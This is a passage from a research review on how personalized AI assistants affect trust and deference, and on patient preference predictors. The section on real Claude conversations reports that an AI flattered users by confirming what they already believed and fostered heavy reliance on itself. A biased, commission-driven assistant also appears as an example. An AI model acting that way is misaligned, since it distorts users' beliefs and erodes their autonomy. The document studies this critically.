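Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people prefer an AI system that resembles them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in the UK spent three to five minutes discussing a contested topic with GPT-5, such as whether space exploration is worth the money. The researchers instructed the model to be extraverted or introverted and to argue for or against the proposition. Participants trusted the model more when it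 shared their opinion. When the researchers analyzed both kinds of match together, the standardized effect on trust was 0.22 for opinion and −0.07 for personality.

In the main experiment of *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026), 100 people completed a Big Five personality questionnaire and then chatted with two versions of GPT-4.1, one with their own personality profile and one with the exact opposite. People felt more affiliation with the version that shared their profile (d = 0.57), and 64% preferred it.

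The studies measured different things. Castiello and colleagues did not ask about trust or offer any advice. Their affiliation score averaged responses to six statements, two of which were "I felt that we are similar" and "I felt that they were different from me". Rating the mirroring version as similar mainly shows that the mirroring worked. But participants also felt better understood by that version and were more willing to chat with it again, so the score reflects more than recognized similarity. Eder and colleagues asked about warmth and satisfaction as well as trust, and found no benefit from a matching personality on any of them.

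The task probably explains some of the difference. Castiello and colleagues asked people to find out whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person, which depends directly on its personality. In a debate about taxes or space travel, the other side's opinion is obvious and its personality matters less. But personality also seemed to matter in a practical task. In *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026), 150 people planned a trip with an agent that expressed all five personality traits weakly, moderately or strongly. Users gave higher ratings, including on trust, to agents whose personalities were closer to their own. The moderate agent got the best ratings overall, but it was probably also the closest match for many people, so the effect of similarity is hard to separate from a general liking for a moderate manner.

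People's preference for a matching assistant seems to depend largely on what it is compared with. Castiello and colleagues compared the matching version with its opposite. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable and not very anxious, so the opposite of a typical person is disagreeable and anxious. The opposite version did write more negative messages, and the preference for the matching version was strongest among agreeable and extraverted people, whose opposites would be the least pleasant company. In the stock experiment, Rahman and colleagues compared the matching style with a plain one, and liking and trust barely changed. People may be avoiding an unpleasant partner more than seeking one like themselves.

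Similarity still seems to matter. In an earlier experiment by Castiello and colleagues, 89 people chatted with an anxious version of GPT-4 and a calm one. People liked the calm version better on average. But more anxious people felt more affiliation with the anxious version (a correlation of 0.30), which a general preference for cheerful company cannot explain.

The benefits of fitting an agent to its user's personality may also take time to appear. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026), 90 people recalled moments from the past week and rated messages encouraging exercise that a language model would have sent them at the time. Giving the model a person's Big Five scores did not improve the ratings of individual messages. People who saw a larger share of messages written using their scores did rate the messages as more personal and appropriate. But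 the models chose when to send a message, so these shares were not entirely random, and people with larger shares may have differed in other ways.

These findings do not show that people defer to an AI because they like its resemblance to them. Eder and colleagues found that people rated the AI that shared their opinion as more persuasive, but changed their opinions more after talking with the one that disagreed. Part of that change may have happened without the AI's influence. People whose first answers were more critical than usual will tend to look less critical the second time, whatever the AI argues. The experiment could not measure this drift because every participant talked with an AI.

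### Five days with an assistant that remembers

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but people who use an assistant with memory get to know it over weeks. One would expect trust to grow as the assistant learns more about them. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites several studies in which people who saw a system as more personalized also trusted it more.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at Google DeepMind. For five days in a row, 992 people talked with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes. One group's model received a summary of their earlier conversations. A second group's model received a description based on a long questionnaire they had filled in before the study. The third group's model had only the current conversation to draw on.

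People rated both personalized models as much more tailored to them than the third (d = 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for the questionnaire), but they did not feel closer to these models or consider them more competent or useful. Closeness, perceived competence and willingness to take the model's advice rose from day to day in all three groups, so people seemed to be getting used to the model whether or not it was personalized.

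On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from the personalized models than from the unpersonalized one (d = −0.35 for memory and −0.41 for the questionnaire). The memory model had no memories yet, so it differed from the unpersonalized model only in its instructions, which told it how to tailor its replies to the user. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that seems to know someone too soon may feel presumptuous, and also that the difference in instructions may explain the result. The memory group's result favors the second explanation because the model had nothing to recall, though it may still have put people off by acting familiar. By the fifth day, the questionnaire group's reluctance had shrunk by roughly half, while the memory group's had not clearly changed.

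At the end, participants had to think of unusual uses for a household object while the AI made suggestions, some of them impossible. They believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. The personalized groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the other groups. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (d = 0.17), but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

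Memory may also have affected how much people told the model. People in all groups disclosed more about themselves each day, but the number of disclosures grew about 60% faster in the memory group. The groups gave similar answers when asked how intimate their conversations had been. Disclosing something is a way of acting on trust, and here too people's behavior changed in a way that their questionnaire answers did not show.

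### Following advice about one's own life

Many people ask AI about their health, work or marriage. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Most discussed a problem with their own health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

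In the control group, 59.5% said the same about whatever advice had come up while they chatted about their hobbies. Much of the headline figure therefore reflects how readily people report following any advice. They may overestimate how much they followed it or want to please the researchers, and a suggestion to try a new recipe is easy to follow. The 16-point difference better measures how much more people acted on advice about their problems, although that advice was probably harder to follow.

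Among participants whose personal details and answers to questions about the problem were available to GPT-4o, 77.7% said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose model had no information about them in advance. The gap of 4 points could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 8. It is much smaller than the 24-point gap in the stock experiment, where people decided a few minutes after hearing the arguments and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Luettgau and colleagues think that assistants with months of memories could have a larger effect, but Akbulut and colleagues' trial, in which memories accumulated for five days, gives little support for that so far.

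People followed advice about serious matters almost as often as advice about small ones, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said they had followed it. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't adjust their reliance to the stakes. But sensible advice about a severe problem may be to see a doctor, and following that isn't a sign of too much trust. The researchers also had a second model screen the advice and replace anything harmful. It replaced advice for about 1% of participants, so people were mostly following sound advice.

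Following the advice did not leave people better off than chatting about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, and two to three weeks later there was no difference. By then, people whose model had information about them felt slightly better than those whose model did not, but no better than the control group. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, including in the control group. People who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow advice and feel better, with or without the AI.

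People may defer this readily because they start out trusting AI advice and seldom find out that it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received advice from language models of varying reliability. In one experiment they followed it 83% of the time on the first question, before they could have learned how good it was. Once they were told the right answers, they relied less on the unreliable models, but they did not adjust this way to advice from other people. Someone who follows an AI's advice to leave a marriage will never see how the marriage would have gone otherwise, so she lacks the feedback that made participants more careful.

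### What the system knows and what it appears to know

An assistant that knows its user can affect how much the user defers to it in at least three ways. It can use what it knows to give better advice, which is the only one of the three that gives the user a good reason to defer more. It can mention what it knows, so that the same advice sounds more relevant. The user can also learn from a label or an advertisement that the assistant is personalized, and so expect its advice to fit.

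The stock experiment isolated the second way, since the AI's recommendation did not depend on the participant, and the effect was large. The medical experiments by Longoni and her co-authors show the third, since just describing the AI system's care as personalized removed the preference for a human. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the memory model acted personalized on the first day, when it had no information about its users, and people became less willing to take its advice. Appearing to know someone can therefore raise deference or lower it. The difference may be that the stock-picking AI, unlike the memory model, used real facts about the participant's job and household.

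In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, GPT-4o could choose advice that suited the user's circumstances and could also mention those circumstances, and it probably did both. It did not give more advice when it had personal information, so people were not picking from a longer list. But the trial cannot show whether people followed the advice more often because it was better for them or because it sounded more like them.

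An experiment could separate these explanations by giving half the participants advice that a model chose using their own records, and the other half advice that it chose using a stranger's. The advice would mention no personal details. In each half, the researchers would tell some people that the assistant had studied their records and tell the others nothing. If people followed advice based on their own records more even when they had been told nothing, they would be responding to how well it fitted them. If people who heard the claim followed the advice more, whoever's records the model had used, they would be responding to the claim itself.

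### Handing over judgement in real conversations

Participants in a trial know that researchers are watching, and they stop taking part when it ends. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where people handed over their judgement. They used an automated tool that rates conversations without showing users' messages to the researchers. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

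The researchers did not count deference as a harm in itself, since children rightly defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to let someone else decide. They call a person disempowered if her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not her own, or her actions go against her values. They looked for conversations that could lead to one of these outcomes, where someone might come away with a false belief, let the AI decide what is right or wrong, or let it make a decision that depends on her own values.

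Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which Sharma and colleagues treat as making the other outcomes more likely. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, subjects on which friends and family usually give advice.

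Some users deferred heavily to the AI. In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked "what should I say" to someone they were dating. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, the AI wrote their messages and gave advice such as waiting three or four hours before sending. Many seemed to send the messages word for word. In another group, users asked permission for everyday decisions and wrote things like "you know better than me". A few users later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, including one who wrote, "It wasn't me."

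The study gives a rate of severe cases per conversation but not the share of people affected, which would show how common the problem is. If every conversation carried an independent risk of 1 in 1,000, a person who had 500 conversations in a year would have a 39% chance of at least one severe case. The real share of people affected must be far lower, because the same vulnerable users probably account for many of the cases.

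Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations flagged for moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others. Approval and deference rose together in the rated conversations, whereas people in the stock experiment changed their decisions without rating the AI any higher. Flattery may explain the difference, since the AI in some flagged conversations enthusiastically confirmed what users already believed, while the stock-picking AI argued for its own ranking. The difference may also come from who gives feedback, because users choose whether to rate a conversation. Sharma and colleagues also found that flagged conversations became more common in this feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell whether the assistants, the users or the kind of person who leaves feedback had changed.

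These conversations show what users wrote, but as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out, chat records leave people's private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. A woman who asks Claude whether to leave her boyfriend may then call her sister, for example. Privacy rules also limited Sharma and colleagues to one conversation at a time, so they could not see whether people defer more to an assistant as it accumulates memories of them. Anthropic or OpenAI could find out by comparing the same users' conversations before and after they switch on memory, or better, by switching it on first for a random half of a group of volunteers.

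## How much deference better prediction would justify

The user who wrote "you know better than me" to a chatbot was relying on an argument, even if she had never spelled it out. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. The system predicts me better than my friends and family do, and better than I do.
2. Whoever predicts me better knows me better.
3. On matters that concern me, I should follow whoever knows me better.
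4. So I should follow the system.

The evidence only partly supports the claim that AI systems predict people better than their friends and family do. On average, some models beat friends at guessing a person's questionnaire scores or reactions to jokes, but the margin is usually small, and accuracy is measured against the person's own answers. Hardly anyone has tested whether a model predicts a person better than she predicts herself. Even if one does, it doesn't follow that she should accept its predictions in full.

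### The weight that a better estimate earns

A woman wants to know what a night in a certain hotel would be worth to her, so that she can compare it with the price. She makes an estimate, and so does her AI assistant. Over many hotels, judged by what she says each night was worth afterwards, her estimates are typically off by $20 and the assistant's by $15. (Strictly, these are the standard deviations of the errors.) Neither is biased, meaning that neither tends to guess too high or too low. She can mix the two estimates:

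final estimate = (1 − w) × her estimate + w × the assistant's estimate

Here w is the weight of advice. If s is the size of her errors, m the size of the model's, and c the correlation between them, the average squared error of the mixture is

(1 − w)²s² + w²m² + 2w(1 − w)csm

The value of w that makes this as small as possible is

w = (s² − csm) / (s² + m² − 2csm)

If her errors and the assistant's are unrelated (c = 0), the best weight on the assistant's estimate is 400 / (400 + 225) = 0.64. The mixture is then typically off by $12, less than either estimate alone. Her guess is worse than the assistant's but still improves the result, because their errors partly cancel out.

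| Correlation between the errors (c) | Best weight on the model | Typical error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | $12.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | $13.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | $14.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | $15.00 |

Full deference is best only when c equals m/s, which is 0.75 here, because her estimate then adds nothing. When c is higher, the best weight on the assistant's figure is more than 1, so the best estimate lies past that figure, on the side away from hers. This is because both tend to err in the same direction and she errs further. Few people could know c precisely enough to use this.

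The correlation depends on where the assistant gets its information. Suppose the woman believes she loves rural quiet but is always bored by the second evening. An assistant that learned her tastes from what she writes about herself will make the same mistake, but one with records of which hotels she booked twice may not. In the extreme case, an assistant that just repeats her view has c = 1 and m = s. The formula then gives 0/0 because every weight produces the same estimate.

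People who move too little towards advice can still make smaller errors than they would by deferring completely. In the pooled experiments by Bailey and colleagues, people moved 37% of the way towards advice from an adviser of no stated quality. If the woman moved that far, with c = 0, her typical error would be about $13.80, compared with $15 if she deferred completely. She could do better without finding the ideal weight, since simply averaging the two estimates would reduce her typical error to $12.50.

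The $15 must also be the assistant's typical error for this woman in particular. Companies can measure how accurate a model is for the average user, but models do worse with people whose tastes are unusual. If the assistant's typical error for her were $30, the best weight on its estimate would be 0.31. She should then rely mostly on her own guess, though combining it with the assistant's estimate would still reduce her typical error from $20 to $16.60.

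### When the provider has a stake

Suppose the assistant's provider earns a commission on bookings, and its estimates run $15 too high on average. Squared bias adds to squared random error, so the assistant's total error is √(15² + 15²), or about $21. With c = 0, the best weight falls from 0.64 to 0.47. If she doesn't know about the bias and keeps to 0.64, her typical error is $15.40. If she defers completely, it is $21, which is worse than if she had ignored the assistant.

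If she knew the size of the bias, she could subtract it, but a single accuracy figure may hide it. A model with random errors of $10 and a bias of about $11 has a total error of $15, the same as the unbiased model in the first example. The formula gives both models the same weight for a single booking, but their effects differ a great deal over a hundred bookings. The unbiased model's random errors cancel out, leaving her with a few nights she regrets and a few bargains she missed. The biased model raises her estimate by about $7 every time, which benefits the provider, and those small gains add up across millions of users.

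A provider can introduce such a bias without intending to. A recommender trained on what people click learns to predict what the woman will click, which may differ from what she is glad to have watched. It may predict her clicks very well and still lead her away from what she wants. To find this out, she needs to compare many of its recommendations with how she felt afterwards, because one bad film is not enough evidence.

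### Predicting someone and knowing them

The step from predicting a person better to knowing them better is the one that Razinsky rejects, with two arguments.

Razinsky describes self-understanding as a continuing activity rather than a stock of facts that could be compared with someone else's. People care about what happens to them, connect it with earlier experiences and reinterpret it, and this attention to themselves is part of what makes them who they are. An algorithm receives only what leaves a trace, such as a click or an eye movement.

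Razinsky's main example comes from Harari, who realized at 21 that he was gay and has asked whether an algorithm that tracked his eyes on a beach could have detected this when he was 14. In Razinsky's view, the algorithm would have detected something earlier, but not what Harari came to know. Coming to understand oneself as gay, with whatever resistance or relief that involves, is part of what being gay is for that person, and an earlier classification can't replace it.

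Razinsky, who makes the second argument, concedes that people know themselves badly. A man's friends may know about his outbursts of rage and what sets them off, while he hardly admits to having them. But Razinsky argues that the denial is as much a part of him as the rage. Each of us overlooks and exaggerates different things, and these distortions make us individuals, so an account that removed them all would fail to describe the person.

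This second argument is weaker than the first. The friends in the example know about both the rage and the denial, and a good model of him could include his blind spots too, predicting that he will shout at the waiter and later say he was perfectly calm. The model lacks the experience of having them, but so does his wife, and Razinsky accepts that a spouse's understanding of someone also differs in kind from that person's understanding of themselves. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that no outsider can know him as he knows himself, not whether his wife or a model knows him better.

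The strongest reply to Razinsky is practical. The man deciding whether to take a job under a difficult manager needs to know whether he will lose his temper there. His friends can predict that better than he can, and perhaps a model could too. His own special kind of understanding does not help him if it gives the wrong answer. Razinsky anticipates this reply and calls it only a partial answer, because the technology companies also claim to be gaining deeper insight into people. That may be a fair criticism of the companies, but it gives the man no reason to ignore the prediction.

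The first argument still holds for questions about a person's beliefs, values and intentions. Razinsky cites the philosopher Renz, who separates knowledge of these from knowledge of one's character and abilities. People may well learn about their character from others, but they have a special authority on what they believe, value and intend. The personality scores that models predict best are about character. A model may rate a woman's conscientiousness more accurately than she does, but that doesn't show it can tell her what to value.

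### From knowing someone to deciding for them

A friend may correctly predict that a woman will go back to a man who treats her badly. That gives her no reason to go back. The friend has predicted what she will do, while she needs to know what would be good for her. Similarly, a model that gives a resolution to exercise a 25% chance of surviving until March has given its user a good reason to plan differently, perhaps by signing up for a class with a neighbor, and no reason to stay on the sofa. (Hearing such a forecast can also change whether it comes true.)

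An adviser who knows what would be good for a person does not gain the right to decide for her. A surgeon knows more about an operation than the patient does but still needs her consent, because it is her body and she will live with the result. Better knowledge justifies influence over a person's estimates, in roughly the proportions the formula gives, but she still decides whether to act on them.

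People can choose to let an AI system decide for them. For many small decisions, such as which of forty similar hotels to book, choosing for themselves may matter less to them than the time it takes. The argument for deference is most persuasive when someone has to decide for a person who can no longer say what they want.

### Patients who cannot say what they want

When patients can no longer make decisions and have left no clear instructions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a spouse or an adult child. Under a standard called substituted judgment, the surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Deciding for a patient under this standard means predicting their choice, so one can ask directly who predicts it best.

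Relatives are moderately good at predicting which treatments a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarize their 2006 review, the usual source on this, in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* In 16 studies, patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, such as being in a coma, and their surrogate decision-makers predicted their answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those assigned by law, and physicians did worse than surrogates in several studies.

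Talking about the patient's wishes beforehand did not clearly make surrogates more accurate either. According to research cited in *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review that found a median accuracy of 71%, includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the subject were considerably more accurate.

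One cause of the errors is that people's own preferences influence their guesses about what someone else wants, as Stephanie Smith and Ian Krajbich found in experiments described in Chicago Booth Review's *Why We're So Bad at Making Choices for Others* (2023). A husband who would want every possible treatment may assume that his wife would too.

The 68% figure may overstate how well relatives predict patients' choices. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered treatments for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so always answering yes would have been right more often. When the choice was between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot, the surrogates were right 87% of the time, while always answering no to the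 procedure would have been right 90.5% of the time.

Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Because 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes to the drug, they would have agreed about 95.1% of the time even if each surrogate had been guessing about a stranger. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, is therefore (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. In the study's fourth scenario, kappa was −0.02.

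### Predicting patients' wishes by computer

Shalowitz and colleagues used opinion polls to derive a single rule for predicting patients' wishes, without any information about the individual patient. The rule was that patients want lifesaving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise do not. In the scenarios it covered, the rule was correct 78.5% of the time, and patients' surrogates, the people closest to them, were correct 78.4% of the time. The test somewhat favored the rule, because the researchers left out scenarios about states of health on which they had no polls, and had to decide what the rule predicted when a scenario described the prognosis vaguely.

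Rid and Wendler (2014) developed the idea into a patient preference predictor in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*. A large survey would record people's characteristics, such as age, education and religion, along with the treatments they would want. A computer would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would most likely prefer.

Critics objected that a patient's treatment should depend on her own values, not on statistics about people like her. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own emails, health records, questionnaire answers and perhaps purchases, ideally with her prior permission. The paper gives the example of S, a married woman of 26 in a persistent vegetative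 state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey might show that most young women like her would refuse it, while her own writings might indicate that she would want it.

The model would also estimate S's process preferences, meaning how she would want others to make the decision (for example, how much say her family should have), and how strongly she would feel about these compared with the treatment itself.

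Since then, researchers have run some early tests:

- *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, a second used data likely to be in health records, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.
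- In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), GPT-4 saw some of a patient's choices between treatments and predicted others with about 70% accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, and then leveled off. GPT-4 is several generations old, so newer models may do better.
- Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people aged 40 and over train an AI agent on their own wishes, then consider whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios. The agent and the participants agreed 86.7% of the time.

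The Swiss study gives the best evidence on whether a model can predict someone's wishes better than their partner can, because the partners and the models predicted the same people's answers. But its models used survey data, while Earp and colleagues imagine a language model trained on a lifetime of emails. How good 70.6% is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, always guessing yes would have been right 65% of the time. The 86.7% comes from a handful of people who had just told the agent what they wanted, and one of the five scenarios described a sudden but treatable illness, for which most people's wishes are probably easy to guess.

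Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that Starke and Jox, two of the researchers behind the Swiss models, had earlier criticized the personalized predictor. One of Starke and Jox's objections was that respecting a patient means understanding her reasons, which takes a shared history with her. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives evidently seldom understand those reasons well enough to predict her choice, and that a model could at least give the family evidence to weigh. It might point them to an email in which the patient, after a friend's father had a stroke, wrote that she would never want to live like that.

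Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can check with certainty a prediction about a particular incapacitated patient. She cannot answer now, and she may die or, if she recovers, may have changed. Researchers can test predictors on people who can still answer, by asking them to imagine being ill, and compare the results with relatives' predictions on the same questions. Earp and colleagues also suggest studying people who are close to losing the capacity to decide. Researchers would record their wishes shortly beforehand, ask again if they recover, and compare the answers with predictions based only on earlier data.

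With accuracy rates this close, following the predictor over the family gains little. Suppose that a husband is right about his wife's wishes 68% of the time and a predictor 70.6% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that wanting and refusing the treatment are equally likely. They will agree in 57% of cases, and when they agree they will be right 84% of the time. When they disagree, the predictor will be right 53% of the time and the husband 47%. The two accuracy figures come from different samples, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a predictor is most useful as a check on the husband's judgment, and that overruling him only because the predictor disagrees is little better than tossing a coin. The assumption of independent errors is fairly plausible, since husbands tend towards what they would want themselves and statistical models towards what is typical.

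### Who patients want to decide

Most patients would want the people close to them to make their treatment decisions. Wendler, Wesley and colleagues' *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions* reports a survey of 1,169 patients at an American hospital. Of those who had already named a surrogate, 78.2% wanted that person to decide, and the rest wanted their doctors to. Of those who had not, 66.1% wanted their family to decide.

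The same patients considered a computer that would tell doctors which treatments people of the same sex and similar age, education and cultural background would want. If they could no longer decide for themselves, 78.9% would want doctors to use it in some way. Of all the patients, 54.1% wanted doctors to pass the prediction to their surrogate or family, who would then decide. Another 17.7% wanted doctors to follow the prediction unless the family objected, and only 7.1% wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected.

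People who have acted as surrogates feel much the same. Of the 26 interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the idea of a predictor but thought surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five said they would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests rather than trying to guess her wishes. Some of the 26 worried that hospitals might use a predictor to deny expensive care. Such a predictor would be like the biased hotel adviser, but the stakes would be higher and the patient would have no chance to find out afterwards that the advice was wrong.

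People like the alternative even less when it is purely statistical. In *Surrogate decision making*, Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014) had 618 people in an online study rank six ways of making a decision on their behalf. The most popular was a surrogate they chose themselves, followed by a family discussion and a family vote. A statistical rule was among the least popular, along with a doctor and a relative assigned by law.

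These rankings do not follow accuracy. In a second study with 64 families, the chosen surrogates predicted the patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time and the relatives assigned by law did so 70% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 41% of the families, the two were the same person. People evidently care about choosing the surrogate themselves, whoever they choose.

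Part of this preference rests on a mistake. Patients in Wendler and colleagues' study most often said they wanted their family to decide because their loved ones knew what treatment they would want. A woman who wants her husband to decide only for that reason should at least want him to see the prediction. If a predictor ever became much more accurate than he is, she should want doctors to follow it.

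But accuracy is often not the only reason, and a woman who knows that her husband is the worse predictor may still reasonably want him to decide. The inequality for choosing between a friend's film recommendation and an algorithm's also applies here. If getting the treatment she would have chosen is worth 100 points to her, a lead of 2.6 percentage points is worth 2.6 points, and she should prefer her husband if having him decide is worth more than that. She might prefer him if she is nearly indifferent between the treatments, as people often are when the choice is between a short life and a slightly longer one in a hospital bed. She might also prefer him if she cares more about what he will have to live with afterwards than about what happens to her body when it no longer feels much. Earp and colleagues accept that concern for family is a major part of most people's treatment preferences,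 so a prediction that leaves it out does not fully capture what she wants.

A husband at his wife's bedside can see that she is in pain nobody foresaw and change his mind about her treatment. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) criticizes existing proposals for ignoring the setting, the passage of time and the patient's relationships, all of which matter in intensive care, where the outlook can change from one day to the next. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the worry that a highly accurate predictor would take away the husband's freedom to change his mind. If everyone regarded its prediction as the patient's own answer, relatives and doctors might feel obliged, or even be legally obliged, to follow it against their sense of what was best for her.

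When a patient has said she wants her husband to decide, the main argument for letting him is that the doctors know this wish, whereas the predictor's answer about the treatment is a guess. Following the guess would override a wish she stated in favor of one she probably had. This argument weakens as the predictor improves. If it were 95% accurate and her husband 68%, she would have to value his deciding enough to accept a 27-point lower chance of getting the treatment she would want. Some people who now choose their husbands would presumably reconsider.

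She could avoid much of the problem by settling it while she is well. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) argues for using digital tools to help people state their wishes instead of inferring them later. Earp and colleagues now welcome a related suggestion that a personalized predictor could draft a person's advance directive for her to correct. She would then see its mistakes about her while she could still object to them, and could write down whether doctors should follow the predictor or her husband when the two disagree.

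Six of the 15 people in the study by Sim and colleagues could not identify anyone they trusted to decide for them. Some participants imagined the agent as an advocate that would learn their preferences over time and speak for them, or as a proxy whose decisions a human would have to approve. For someone without a trusted person, the alternative to the predictor is a doctor or public guardian who has never met them, and even a prediction that is right only 70% of the time may be the best available account of their wishes.

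## How a prediction about oneself changes what one does

When people see a prediction of their own choice before they make it, the prediction may influence what they do. Seeing a self-fulfilling prediction makes people more likely to do what it predicts, while seeing a self-defeating one makes them less likely to. Neither effect can occur when a model predicts what an incapacitated patient would choose, because she never learns the prediction.

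Both definitions compare what a person does after seeing the prediction with what she would have done otherwise. Suppose a woman would have spent $50 on dinner, but an app tells her that she will spend $60, and she then spends $54. The prediction was wrong but partly self-fulfilling. The weight of advice formula, with the prediction as the advice and $50 as her first estimate, gives the share of the gap she moved: (54 − 50) / (60 − 50) = 0.4. If she spent $45 to defy the prediction, the share would be −0.5. The formula is undefined when the prediction matches what she would have spent anyway, yet that is when a person who hates being predictable has most reason to do something else. Researchers can't observe the same dinner with and without the prediction, so most compare people who see a prediction with people who don't.

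### Repaying what the algorithm predicted

In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023), 566 people played the borrower in a game of trust. An investor has 10 units of money, worth 10 cents each, and either keeps them all or gives them all to the borrower. The researchers triple any money given, so the borrower receives 30 units and can repay any amount, including nothing. The investor profits only if the borrower repays more than 10 units.

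A program trained on 1,048 earlier observations from a German university used borrowers' survey answers to predict whether each would repay more than 10 units. It was right 63% of the time on test data. Borrowers didn't know their own prediction when they decided. Each stated how much they would repay if the program had predicted more than 10 and how much if it had predicted 10 or less, and the actual prediction determined which amount counted. This let the researchers see how the same person responded to a right and a wrong prediction without lying to anyone.

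Borrowers in a group without predictions repaid 12.15 units on average. The other groups repaid as follows.

| Who made the prediction, and whether the investor saw it | Predicted to repay more than 10 | Predicted to repay 10 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, investor saw it | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Algorithm, investor did not see it | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Human experts, investor saw it | 13.77 | 12.03 |
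| Human experts, investor did not see it | 13.58 | 10.74 |

Wrong predictions caused most of the change in repayments. Borrowers whom a survey question marked as inclined to repay kindness gave back 13.73 units without a prediction, but 9.49 when the investor had seen the algorithm predict a low repayment. Those marked as less inclined gave back 9.41 units without a prediction and 12.46 when the investor had seen it predict a high one. Correct predictions had no clear effect, as one would expect if predictions mainly influence people who would otherwise have done something else. The survey question was only a rough guide, however, and correctly predicted just 63.4% of the repayments in the group without predictions.

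Borrowers seem to have learned little about themselves from the prediction, but it changed what they thought the investor expected. Without a prediction, they thought the investor expected 12.56 units back. If the investor had seen a prediction of low repayment and invested anyway, they thought he expected only 5.79. Once Bauer and Gill accounted for these beliefs, the effect of the predictions almost disappeared. Borrowers could tell themselves that the investor had known he would get little back, a self-serving belief because it justified keeping more of the money.

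The excuse worked less well when the prediction came from human experts. Borrowers thought the investor expected about as little (6.37 units), but they repaid 12.03. They assumed investors considered the experts' predictions more accurate than the algorithm's (73.1% versus 63.6%), so they may have seen investing against the experts' prediction as a kindness they ought to return. Investors in fact rated the two about equally accurate.

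The design probably exaggerates the effect. Someone who answers the same question twice, once for each prediction, can see that only the prediction has changed and may feel that their answer should change too. A user who sees only one prediction gets no such hint. Borrowers also decided what to repay before they stated what they thought the investor expected, so some may have reported a low expectation to justify a low repayment.

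### Living up to a label

A prediction can also describe the kind of person someone is. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) gave people randomly assigned descriptions of their own moral values. Participants chose whether a donor kidney should go to an imaginary patient who would live longer with it or to another who had more children to support.

In an experiment with 322 people, participants first rated how much features such as race should count in choosing between patients. Some then read that an AI system had found they cared more about life expectancy than about dependents, or the reverse. Those given the life expectancy label chose the patient with the longer life expectancy 56% of the time, compared with 45% for people who got no label. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. The label about dependents moved choices by 5 percentage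 points in the expected direction, which could easily be chance.

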